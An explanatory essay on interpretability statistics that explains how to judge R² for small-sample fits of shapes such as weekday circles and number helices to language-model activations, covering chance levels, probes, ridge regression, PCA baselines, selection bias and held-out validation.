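# Explained variance and validation for small-sample fits in interpretability research

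## What is fitted, and what explained variance measures

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Many results concern the geometry of these numbers. Researchers record what a language model computes for each concept in a small family, such as the days of the week, the months or the whole numbers below 100, and find that the resulting points lie near a simple shape such as a line, circle or helix. They usually support this finding with the explained variance, written R², which is the share of the variation among the points that the shape accounts for. With only seven or twelve concepts, R² can be high even when no such shape exists. How high depends on the number of free parameters and on choices about averaging, dimension reduction and the formula for R².

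### From prompts to seven points

A language model splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. Each layer in turn computes an update for each token from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, d is 4,096, so each activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

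The activation at the word "Monday" depends on the text before it as well as the word itself, so "Monday" has no single activation. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) therefore wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each with all seven days to get 140 prompts. They then averaged the activations over each day's 20 prompts. This gave seven concept averages, which are n = 7 points in d = 4,096 dimensions.

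Averaging activations across sentences removes much of the variation between sentences, so an R² calculated on the averages leaves that variation out. In 16-token excerpts of web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scatter within the plane of the weekday circle by 0.65 of the circle's radius (root mean square). Suppose the seven weekday averages lay exactly on a circle, with that much scatter around each and equal numbers of activations for each day. The circle would then explain 100% of the variance among the averages, but only 1/(1 + 0.65²), or about 70%, of the variance among single activations in the same plane.

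### The encoding fit

Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and give day i the angle θᵢ = 2πi/7. A circle through the activation space then has the form

$$x_i \approx c + a\cos\theta_i + b\sin\theta_i$$

where xᵢ is the average activation for day i, and c, a and b are vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The vector c is the centre, and a and b set the plane and size of the loop. Although the shape is curved, this is an ordinary linear regression. The researcher fixes the angles in advance, so the cosine and sine are just two columns of known numbers (1 and 0 for Monday, 0.62 and 0.78 for Tuesday, and so on), and least squares finds the coefficients that multiply them. With evenly spaced angles the solution is short enough to write down: c is the mean of the seven points, a is 2/7 times the sum of xᵢ cos θᵢ, and b is the same with sines. Nothing forces a and b to have equal length or to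 stand at right angles, so the fitted loop is in general an ellipse.

A regression that predicts activations from concept values, as this one does, is an encoding fit. It has k = 2 basis functions, the cosine and sine, and with the intercept there are p = 3 coefficients per dimension. The fit consists of 4,096 separate regressions, one per dimension, each of which estimates three coefficients from seven numbers. The totals are 12,288 coefficients and 28,672 numbers, but the ratio of three to seven matters more, and it does not depend on d.

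The columns depend on the shape being fitted. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a helix to the activations of the numbers 0 to 99 in the language model GPT-J. They used at most nine basis functions, consisting of the number itself plus a sine and a cosine for each of up to four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100).

### The decoding fit

The regression can also run the other way and predict the concept value from the activation:

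$$\cos\theta_i \approx u_0 + u\cdot x_i, \qquad \sin\theta_i \approx v_0 + v\cdot x_i$$

Here u and v are vectors of 4,096 coefficients. This is a decoding fit, which researchers usually call a probe. A linear regression needs one coefficient per input, plus an intercept, for every number it predicts. The decoding fit has 4,096 inputs and the encoding fit has two, so they have very different parameter counts per predicted number.

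Some choice of u and v fits all seven targets exactly, unless the seven averages lie in a flat space of fewer than six dimensions. This is true whether the targets put the days in calendar order, alphabetical order or any other order. The in-sample R² of an unrestricted probe on seven averages is therefore 1 and carries no information.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, when they looked for weekday circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", reduced each activation to its coordinates along the five directions in which the activations varied most, and trained the probe on those five numbers.

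| Fit | Coefficients per predicted number | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding, circle, seven averages | 3 | 7 |
| Decoding from all 4,096 dimensions, seven averages | 4,097 | 7 |
| Decoding from five directions, as in Engels and colleagues | 5 | 49 |

The 49 points in the last row combine seven days with seven durations, so they provide less evidence than 49 independent concepts would.

The same paper also used an encoding fit, called Explanation via Regression, to study how Mistral 7B represents the answer day. The directions of largest variance showed no obvious circle for the answer day, so the researchers regressed the activations on indicator functions for the starting day and the duration, subtracted what these explained, and looked at the remainder. In layer 25, the remainder showed a clear circle with the answer days in order around it.

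### Explained variance in one dimension and in many

Take a single dimension j of the activation. Let SSTⱼ be the sum of squared deviations of the seven values from their mean, and SSEⱼ the sum of squared errors that the fit leaves. Then

$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{SSE_j}{SST_j}$$

A fit that reproduces every value scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. A least-squares fit with an intercept cannot score below 0 on the data used to fit it, but it will on other data if its predictions are worse than predicting the mean.

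For many dimensions, the usual definition adds up the errors and the deviations before dividing:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j SSE_j}{\sum_j SST_j} = \sum_j w_j R_j^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{SST_j}{\sum_m SST_m}$$

The right-hand side follows from replacing each SSEⱼ with SSTⱼ(1 − Rⱼ²). The pooled R² is therefore the mean of the per-dimension R² values, weighted by each dimension's share of the total variance. Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions holds 90% of the total variance, and the fit explains 98% of that dimension's variance and 10% of the variance in each of the others. The pooled R² is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.89. An unweighted mean over dimensions would be 0.10.

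Both numbers are correct, but the pooled one has an advantage over the plain average because it does not change when the coordinate axes are rotated. However, a reader who sees 0.89 may think the shape extends across the whole activation, when it may extend along only one direction.

### Principal components and the ceiling they set

Principal component analysis (PCA) measures this concentration. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue (the variance along that direction) divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) measures effective dimension as the number of components needed to reach 95% of the variance.

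A few components often hold nearly all of the variance. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports an example for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output. In Gemma-2B-IT, the first component held 79% of the variance on average, the second 12% and the third 4%. A fit that captured only the first component would have an average explained variance of 0.79.

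The dominant direction may also have little to do with the concept under study. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a correlation above 0.999 between the coordinate along the first component and the length of the activation vector, using 65,535 activations from layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B. A basis function that correlated with vector length would appear to fit such data well.

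PCA also gives an upper limit on the R² of every encoding fit. In a fit with k basis functions, each prediction is the centre plus a combination of k fixed vectors, so all the predictions lie in a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. The first k principal components span the k-dimensional flat subspace with the smallest squared error, so the R² of the fit cannot exceed their combined share of the variance. For the weekday circle, the limit is the share of the first two components. Seven points span at most six dimensions around their mean, and if they varied equally in all six, no circle could explain more than a third of the variance.

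An R² is easier to interpret alongside its ceiling. A circle with an R² of 0.60 under a ceiling of 0.62 explains almost as much variance as any two basis functions could. If the ceiling is 0.95, the same R² means the points lie close to a plane but not very close to the fitted loop in it.

A fit may not reach this ceiling, because the shape may lie in later components. Gupta and colleagues applied PCA to 210 activations from prompts that combined a weekday with a time of day. The first component (19.5% of the variance) varied almost exclusively with the time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third (13.5% and 11.5%). The first two components together explain 33% of the variance, but a fit confined to the weekday plane could explain at most 25%.

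Many studies run PCA first and calculate R² only on the retained components, so the denominator excludes the discarded variance. The R² for the full activation is this figure multiplied by the share of variance that PCA retained. For example, an R² of 0.90 on five components that hold 60% of the variance is an R² of 0.54 on the full activation.

### A comparison that changed with the formula

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the weekday study, found a different problem of definition when he tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers had taken its high explained variance as a sign that activations really consist of such sums. Heimersheim compared it with k-means clustering, a much cruder method that replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster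 centres. He used Pythia-70M, a model with 512-dimensional activations, and as many centres as the autoencoders had dictionary entries (about 4,000 or 16,000).

At first, clustering appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders that used more than 100 directions at a time matched it. But he had calculated the pooled R² for the clusters, while the autoencoder figures came from a public benchmark with another formula. The benchmark divided each activation's squared error by that same activation's squared distance from the mean, and then averaged the ratios. Joshua Engels pointed out the mismatch. Once Heimersheim used one definition for every point, clustering explained 72 to 87%, which put it about level with basic autoencoders and below the better ones, which often exceed 90%. He concluded that the result was evidence neither for sparse autoencoders nor against them.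 (He had also forgotten to subtract the mean in the variance calculation. Correcting that barely moved the numbers.)

The two formulas can give different values for the same fit. For example, a fit to four points at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) might leave a squared error of 1 at each far point and 0.5 at each near one. The pooled formula gives 1 − 3/202, or 0.985, while the average of ratios gives 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 0.745. The near points have little effect on the pooled value but carry half the weight in the average. The formulas agree exactly when all points are equally far from the mean, as on a perfect circle, but may differ on a long line or a stretched helix.

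### Overfitting

Adding a basis function never lowers the in-sample R², because least squares can give the new function a coefficient of zero. In practice R² nearly always rises, even when the function is unrelated to the data.

Four coin tosses, scored as 1 or −1, might give the values 1, −1, 1, −1 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to these values explains 20% of their variance. A cubic curve has four coefficients, so it can pass through all four points and explain 100%. At position 4, the same cubic predicts −15, although a toss can only give 1 or −1. The cubic has fitted the chance results of four tosses, and explained variance on those same tosses cannot reveal this.

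The weekday averages behave in the same way. A fit that uses a constant and the sine and cosine of θ, 2θ and 3θ has seven coefficients per dimension for seven points, so it is exact for any seven activations in any order. Gupta and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through their seven averages with a spline, which also fits exactly because it passes through every point by construction. They checked that the shortest closed tour of the seven points visits the days in calendar order, a test that an arbitrary set of points would usually fail, and did not offer the spline's R² as evidence. A plain circle has only three coefficients per dimension, but it still explains a third of the variance on average when the activations are unrelated to the day.

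### Three claims that one fit may have to carry

The weakest claim is that researchers can decode the concept from the activations. A decoding fit that succeeds on held-out data supports this claim, which implies little about geometry. For example, if the mean activations for the seven days of the week are all equally far from one another, they don't form a circle, but a probe can still recover the sine and cosine of the day from them perfectly.

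The claim that the activations form a particular shape is stronger and requires an encoding fit. For the equidistant points, a circle would explain exactly a third of the variance, whatever the order of the days, so the two directions of regression give different results here. Even a very good encoding fit describes only the points used to fit it. It doesn't show whether the arc between Monday and Tuesday corresponds to anything in the model.

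R² does not measure whether the network uses the shape to compute its output, because a regression on recorded activations gives the same result whether or not later layers use the pattern. Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2, but the model solved only 8 of their 49 weekday problems and 10 of their 144 month problems, about as many as it would by guessing. The circles may play some other role, but they do not enable GPT-2 to do calendar arithmetic. To find out whether a network uses a shape, researchers have to change the activation inside the running network and measure the effect on the output.

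## Working out the explained variance that chance alone gives

An in-sample R² means little without knowing the R² that the same fit would get on activations unrelated to the concepts. For a least-squares fit, that R² averages k/(n − 1), where n is the number of concept values and k is the number of basis functions.

### Why the mean is k/(n − 1)

The values of one activation dimension for the n concepts form a vector with n entries. Subtracting the mean leaves a vector y whose entries sum to zero, so y lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The k basis functions, with their means subtracted, span a k-dimensional subspace of that space. Least squares finds the point in this subspace nearest to y, which is the projection of y onto the subspace. R² is the squared length of this projection divided by the squared length of y.

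If the activations are unrelated to the concepts, y points in a random direction. Scale it to length 1 and measure it along n − 1 perpendicular axes, the first k of which lie in the subspace. The squares of the n − 1 coordinates add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square has a mean of 1/(n − 1), and R² is the sum of the first k:

$$E[R^2] = \frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{p-1}{n-1}$$

This argument treats all directions as equally likely, which is true of independent normal noise with equal variance. The mean also holds under the weaker assumption that the n measured values are reassigned to the concepts at random. Averaged over all possible assignments, R² is exactly k/(n − 1), however skewed the values are. (The averaged projection matrix has one number along its diagonal and another everywhere else, sends constant vectors to zero, and has trace k. These properties determine it uniquely.) The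 rest of the distribution depends on the values, and a permutation test estimates it from many random reassignments.

### The distribution around the mean

A single random fit can land far from the mean. For normal noise, Soch (2025), in *Distribution under null hypothesis*, proves that R² follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$R^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\frac{k}{2},\ \frac{n-1-k}{2}\right)$$

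The first parameter counts the dimensions inside the subspace and the second those outside it, each divided by two. The variance, derived in Soch's *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (2025), is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R^2) = \frac{2k(n-1-k)}{(n-1)^2(n+1)}$$

The familiar F test uses the same information on a different scale. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Statistical significance test for R²* gives the conversion:

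$$F = \frac{R^2/k}{(1-R^2)/(n-1-k)}$$

Under the null hypothesis, F follows an F distribution with k and n − 1 − k degrees of freedom. The formulas apply to both directions of regression. In an encoding fit, the researcher fixes the predictors (the angles of the days) in advance, while in a probe the predictors are measured activations. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (2020) notes that the same F distribution applies to fixed and random predictors when the true R² is zero. The two cases differ only when the true R² is above zero.

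### Weekdays, months and numbers

A circle has k = 2, and for two basis functions the Beta distribution has a simple tail:

$$P(R^2 > x) = (1-x)^{(n-3)/2}$$

With seven weekdays the exponent is 2. Setting (1 − x)² equal to 0.05 gives x = 0.78, so one in twenty circles fitted to a single dimension of pure noise explains more than 78% of the variance. The explained variance has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.24.

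| Fit to a single activation dimension | n | k | Mean by chance | Value that 5% of random fits exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, one circle | 7 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Weekdays, sines and cosines of θ and 2θ | 7 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Weekdays, sines and cosines of θ, 2θ and 3θ | 7 | 6 | 1.00 | none: always 1 |
| Months, one circle | 12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Numbers 0 to 99, nine basis functions | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

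Random circle fits reach an R² of 0.60 in 16% of cases for the seven weekdays, but in only 1.6% for the twelve months. The fit to 100 numbers uses more than four times as many basis functions as the circle but has a far lower chance level, so even an R² of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance.

### What to count

The k in the formula is the number of independent directions that the basis functions span, which may be smaller than the number of functions. It equals the rank of the design matrix (the table with one row per concept and one column per basis function, plus a column of ones for the intercept) minus one. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the numbers 0 to 99 includes a sine of period 2, and sin(πa) is zero at every whole number a. So k is 8 rather than 9, the mean chance level is 8/99, or 0.08, and the 5% threshold drops from 0.17 to 0.15. A computer evaluates sin(πa)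 with a rounding error on the order of 10⁻¹⁴ at most. This error does no harm unless the researcher rescales every column to unit variance before fitting, which makes the error act as a ninth basis function.

Some redundancy is less obvious. On seven evenly spaced days, cos 4θ takes the same values as cos 3θ, and sin 4θ is sin 3θ with its sign reversed, so adding a fourth frequency to the weekday fit changes nothing.

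The number of coefficients per dimension should be compared with n. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes the helix as using nine parameters, though its coefficient matrix has 900 entries, because the researchers fitted nine coefficients to each of 100 principal components. Nine is the useful figure when compared with the 100 concepts, not with the 10,000 values in the data (100 concepts × 100 components).

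The n in the formula is still the number of concepts when the researcher fits single activations instead of averages. Gupta and colleagues' 140 weekday prompts contain only seven days. A circle fitted to all 140 activations gives the same prediction for every "Monday", so it can only explain differences between days. If those differences made up 60% of the total variance and followed no calendar order, the circle would explain a third of that 60% on average, for an R² of 0.20. Using n = 140 in the formula would wrongly give 0.014.

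Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) measured how much treating repeated samples as independent can distort a test in *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*. They used repeated gut-bacteria samples from patients and gave each patient a random label, shared by all of that patient's samples. A test that treated the samples as independent found a significant effect of the meaningless label in 74% of simulations, at a nominal error rate of 5%. When the test reassigned labels between whole patients, the rate was 5.4%.

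### Thousands of activation dimensions

The pooled R² over many dimensions is a weighted mean of the separate R² values. Each of these has a mean of k/(n − 1) by chance, so the pooled one does as well, whether d is 1 or 4,096. But averaging many independent values produces a result closer to the mean. For m independent dimensions of equal variance, the formula that Manage and colleagues derive for comparing groups carries over to any k basis functions:

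$$R^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\frac{mk}{2},\ \frac{m(n-1-k)}{2}\right)$$

For a circle through seven weekdays, this gives:

| Independent dimensions (m) | Mean | Standard deviation | Value that 5% of random fits exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 4,096 | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.34 |

The formula for the mean also matches real measurements, not only simulated normal noise. Manage and colleagues randomly divided 20 gut-bacteria samples into five groups, which takes k = 4 basis functions, and found a median R² of about 0.21, in line with the formula's 4/19. With 80 samples, the median fell to about 0.05. They propose subtracting the chance level from R² before reporting it, and adjusted R² has a similar effect through rescaling. Both corrections give a meaningless fit a score of zero on average, but they don't measure how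 far a single fit may fall from that average, which is usually the harder question for activations.

Activation dimensions are correlated and have very unequal variances. *A fast non-parametric test of association for multiple traits* (Garrido-Martín, Calvo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the sum of squares explained by chance then approaches a sum of chi-square variables (sums of squared normal variables), weighted by the variances along the principal directions. If one weight is much larger than the others, the pooled R² is close to the R² of a single dimension and varies about as much.

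The participation ratio turns the weights into an effective number of dimensions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines it for the residual stream as

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

where vᵢ is the variance along principal direction i. It equals d if all d directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. Using the participation ratio in place of m in the Beta formula gives a good approximation to the spread.

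A layer's effective number of dimensions can be close to either extreme. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the first principal component holds 93% of the variance at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, which gives a participation ratio of about 1.15. If seven concept averages had that spectrum, 5% of random circles would explain more than about 74% of the variance, even though the model has 768 dimensions. After the network's final normalisation, the first component holds only 6% and the second 2%, which implies a participation ratio above 40 and a standard deviation of 0.04 or less. In randomly initialised copies of the model, the first component holds at most about 5% at any layer, so training creates the dominance seen at layer 4. A single layer's contribution to the residual stream may be spread more widely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that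 such contributions in Llama cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions.

A pooled R² of 0.50 for a weekday circle is therefore ambiguous without the spectrum. Noise would not reach 0.50 if the variance were spread equally over 4,096 directions, but a quarter of random fits would reach or exceed it if one direction dominated.

### Probes that fit any labels

In a decoding fit, the activation dimensions are the predictors, so k is the number of dimensions given to the probe, or their rank if some are redundant. R² therefore rises towards 1 as the researcher adds dimensions, whatever the labels are. *ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on a tool for tracing faults in computer systems, demonstrates this with 500 random predictors and 1,000 data points, for which the formula gives a mean R² of 0.50.

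Once there are n − 1 independent dimensions, the subspace fills the whole space and the projection of y is y itself. R² is then 1 even if the predictors "are just random numbers" (PRIMER-e, *Partitioning*, from the manual of a statistics package for ecologists). *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (2022) places the same transition for linear classifiers where the number of dimensions equals the number of samples. If the data do not fill every direction, the rank replaces the number of dimensions.

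Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions first helps only if the number left is small compared with n. Engels and colleagues used five directions and 49 prompts for their weekday probe. The chance level would be 5/48, or 0.10, if all 49 prompts counted as independent, and 5/6, or 0.83, if only the seven days did. The appropriate figure lies between these and depends on how much the activations for the same day vary from prompt to prompt.

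Yes-or-no probes reach this point even earlier, since they only need a boundary with the right points on each side. A nineteenth-century theorem by Ludwig Schläfli, which *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses in a proof, counts the ways in which a linear classifier can split n points in general position:

$$C(n,q) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Here q is the number of coordinates, plus one for an intercept. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label each of seven days yes or no. A probe with two coordinates can fit 44 of these labelings without error, and one with three can fit 84. With five coordinates the count is 126, and with six it is all 128. A five-coordinate probe that perfectly separates working days from weekends could therefore do the same for almost any division of the week.

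Larger datasets can also be fitted perfectly by chance if they have fewer examples than features. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained probes on 5,376-dimensional activations. A control score for the probe's sensitivity rose from 0.39 with about 218 training examples to 0.62 with 421 and 0.75 with 852. Linear least squares could have fitted any labels at all three sizes, so its in-sample R² would have been 1 each time and would not have shown this improvement.

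### Ridge regression and effective degrees of freedom

Many probes use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error. The penalty keeps the coefficients small, so a ridge probe with 4,096 inputs is less flexible than the number suggests. Its effective degrees of freedom measure what flexibility remains. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) explains degrees of freedom as the number of dimensions in which a model can vary. In ordinary regression this is the number of predictors. For ridge, *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) gives

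$$df = \sum_i h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\lambda}$$

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the centred inputs, so that sᵢ² is the sum of squares along principal direction i. Each direction counts as a fraction hᵢ, close to 1 if its sum of squares is well above λ and close to 0 if it is well below. The total can never exceed the smaller of the number of data points and the number of inputs. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) describes the practical consequence for finance, where a ridge model with more predictors than data points can behave like one with only a few.

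Suppose the seven weekday averages have sums of squares 60, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2 along their six principal directions, and the penalty is 10. The fractions are 0.86, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.17, so the probe has 2.75 effective degrees of freedom. It would be natural to divide this by n − 1 and expect a chance level of 0.46, but that is too low. Ridge shrinks the part of y along direction i to hᵢ times its length, which leaves a squared error of (1 − hᵢ)² of the original. The share explained is therefore 1 − (1 − hᵢ)², or 2hᵢ − hᵢ², and the average in-sample R² for random labels is

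$$E[R^2] = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i \left(2h_i - h_i^2\right)$$

In the example this is 3.89/6, or 0.65. The sum of 2hᵢ − hᵢ² is one of three definitions of degrees of freedom in *A semi-automatic method*, and is the largest of the three whenever the penalty is positive. As λ approaches zero, every fraction approaches 1 and the probe once again fits any labels perfectly. Choosing λ by cross-validation, which scores each candidate penalty on data left out of the fit, reduces this overfitting. In the *ExplainIt!* simulation, the R² of ridge with a penalty chosen this way tended towards the true value of zero.

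### Perfect fits that still predict well

A probe with an in-sample R² of 1 can still be useful, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made this point famous for neural networks. Image classifiers trained with their usual settings reached a perfect training score even after the researchers replaced every label with a random one, yet the same kinds of network classify new images well when trained on correct labels.

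Suppose each measured value in a regression is a true value plus independent noise of variance σ². *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's notebook, compares the error on the training data with the error on fresh measurements at the same inputs. On average, the error on fresh measurements is higher by 2/n times the summed covariance between the noise and the fitted values, which is 2σ² · df/n for a linear method. A fit that passes through every point has df = n and no training error, so its expected error on fresh measurements is 2σ². Half of this comes from the noise in the new measurements and half from the noise in the training data, which the fit reproduces.

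A fit with an in-sample R² of 1 has an R² of about 0.98 on fresh measurements if noise makes up 1% of the variance, and about −1 if the values are nothing but noise.

These figures are the same for every interpolating method (one that passes through all the training points), because they keep the training inputs fixed. At new inputs, the methods differ. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) extends degrees of freedom to this case and shows that an interpolating model with more variables can be effectively simpler than one with fewer. With more variables than data points, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit exactly, and ridge regression picks the shortest as its penalty approaches zero. Adding variables can make that shortest vector shorter, which limits how much fitted noise distorts predictions at new inputs. A probe with 4,096 inputs fitted to seven averages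 may therefore work well on new sentences about Monday, but only testing it on new sentences can confirm this.

### Principal components of random points

PCA's chance level is higher than k/(n − 1) because the method chooses its directions after seeing the data. According to *Sampling-enabled scalable manifold learning unveils the discriminative cluster structure of high-dimensional data* (2024), n principal components account for 100% of the variance whenever the data have more dimensions than points (n − 1 suffice once the mean is subtracted). Finding that six components capture all the variance among the seven days of the week therefore reflects only the number of days.

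The first few components always explain more than an equal share of the variance. For seven random points in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, the excess is small. The top two components explain about 35%, compared with 33% for a circle fixed in advance. The excess grows as the number of points approaches the number of effective dimensions. With 100 random points, the top nine components explain about 12% of the variance in 4,096 equal dimensions and about 29% in 100 equal dimensions. Nine basis functions fixed in advance would explain 9% in both cases.

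Small samples also exaggerate how much variance a truly dominant component explains. In gene-expression data with 74 variables, *Principal Component Analysis When n &lt; p* (2025) reports that the first component should explain about 75% of the variance, but ordinary PCA on five samples put it at about 99% on average. The components may also point in the wrong direction. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) explains that when data vary along one true direction with added noise, PCA can fail to find that direction if the noise is too strong or there are too few samples for the number of dimensions.

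All of this assumes that the random points are independent. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) examines random walks, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step. A long walk in many dimensions has about 61% of its variance in the first principal component and 15% in the second, and its position along each component follows a cosine. Activations for neighbouring numbers or months may also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the proposed shape. If they do, a baseline of independent points underestimates the variance that chance alone would explain.

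### Choosing the best of many predictors

The formulas above also assume that the researcher fixed the basis functions before looking at the activations. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed what happens when the data are used to choose the predictors. He generated 100 rows of random numbers, with one response and 50 predictors unrelated to it. A regression on all 50 has a chance level of 50/99, or 0.51, and its F test is correctly nonsignificant. Freedman then reran the regression with only the predictors that were significant at the lenient level of 0.25. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) repeats this simulation in its chapter on overfitting.

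About 12 or 13 of the 50 predictors pass such a screening. They have the largest accidental correlations, so they retain about 72% of the variance that all 50 explained, and the second regression has an R² of about 0.37. Anyone who saw only this second regression would calculate a chance level of 0.13 and an F value of about 4, far beyond the 5% threshold of roughly 1.9. The second regression appears significant because its F test doesn't account for the predictors that the screening removed, an effect known as Freedman's paradox.

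Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise with 40 data points and 20 noise predictors, using a standard stepwise procedure that adds and drops predictors according to their significance. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. Selection also inflated a real but weak effect, from a true coefficient of 0.05 to an average estimate of 0.168 when the predictor was selected. Averaging over all possible models, weighted by how well each one fitted for its size, raised the intervals' coverage to about 95%. Lukacs and colleagues stress that stepwise selection was only an example, and that the problem comes from picking a single best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions from it alone.

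The same error is possible with seven weekdays, even though there are only three candidate circles. Besides the calendar circle, a researcher could fit one with the angle 2θ or 3θ, which places consecutive days two or three positions apart. On a single dimension of noise, each circle explains a third of the variance on average, and the three shares always add up to 1. The largest share averages 11/18, or 0.61. It exceeds 0.78 in 15% of cases, three times the rate for a circle chosen in advance.

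## Holding out data when there are few points

Fitting the shape to part of the data and measuring how well it predicts the rest is a more direct check than comparing R² with its chance level. With seven weekdays, the result depends heavily on which part the researcher leaves out.

### What counts as a data point

The 140 weekday activations from Gupta and colleagues cover 20 sentence templates but only seven concept values, the days of the week. A researcher can hold out either templates or days.

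Suppose a researcher averages each day's activations over 16 of the 20 templates, fits a circle to the seven averages, and tests it on averages from the other four templates. If each day's average hardly changes between the two sets of templates, the test points nearly match the training points, and the held-out R² nearly equals the in-sample R². A circle fitted to activations unrelated to the calendar still scores about 0.33 on average, and a curve with seven coefficients per dimension scores close to 1, whatever the order of the days. This split checks only whether averaging over templates gives a precise enough estimate for each day. To test the shape, the researcher has to remove all 20 "Wednesday" activations, fit the circle to the other six days, and predict Wednesday.

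Probes show the same difference. A probe trained on seven equidistant averages recovers every day perfectly, but it fails on Wednesday if Wednesday is left out of training. Wednesday's average is equally far from the other six, so it is no closer to Tuesday's than to Saturday's. The exact-fitting probe with the smallest coefficients therefore predicts the mean of the other six days' values for Wednesday, which gives a held-out R² of 0.

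In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on smartphone recordings of people sitting, walking or climbing stairs. With data from two people and a random split of the records, the classifier misclassified 2% of test records. When they tested it on a person absent from the training data, it misclassified 27%. With 30 people, the error for new people fell to 7–9%, while the random split still gave about 2%.

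*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) defines the unit to hold out by what will be new when someone uses the result. By this rule, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units if the claim is about new people. Repeatedly splitting the data by recording makes the score more stable, but the score still measures performance on people already in the training data.

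A probe trained on language data can memorise a label for each word. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) explains that testing on unseen words is difficult in running text because training and test sentences share most of their words, and the words that appear only in the test set tend to be rare. Hand-picked sets of words or phrases are easier to split. For example, *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) trained probes on sentences containing 21 phrases and tested them on sentences containing 7 others, then repeated the experiment with the 7 test phrases chosen at random.

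### Held-out R² and its reference

Held-out R² compares the shape's prediction errors with those of a simpler prediction, the mean:

$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_{(-i)})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{(-i)})^2}$$

Here ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the shape's prediction for point i and ȳ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the mean, both calculated without the group of points (the fold) that contains i. For activations, both sums also run over all dimensions. The value is negative whenever the shape predicts worse than the mean, and it has no lower limit.

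Other definitions replace the training mean with the mean of the held-out points, or calculate a separate R² for each fold and average the results. Simmons (2026) shows how much this choice matters in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, which examines a psychology paper's reanalysis of an experiment from 15 laboratories. The model predicted a rating from 1 to 9 based only on which of two conditions a participant was in. The median in-sample R² was 0.051, but tenfold cross-validation gave a median of −0.128, which the psychology paper interpreted as overfitting.

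The lowest score, −0.88, came from a laboratory with 113 participants. Simmons traced it to one fold with an R² of −8.08. The 11 people in that fold all gave ratings of 7 or more, with a mean of 8.73, while the mean of the training data was 6.91. The formula compared the model with the fold's own mean, which nobody could have known in advance. The regression for this fold was almost the same as for a fold that scored 0.019.

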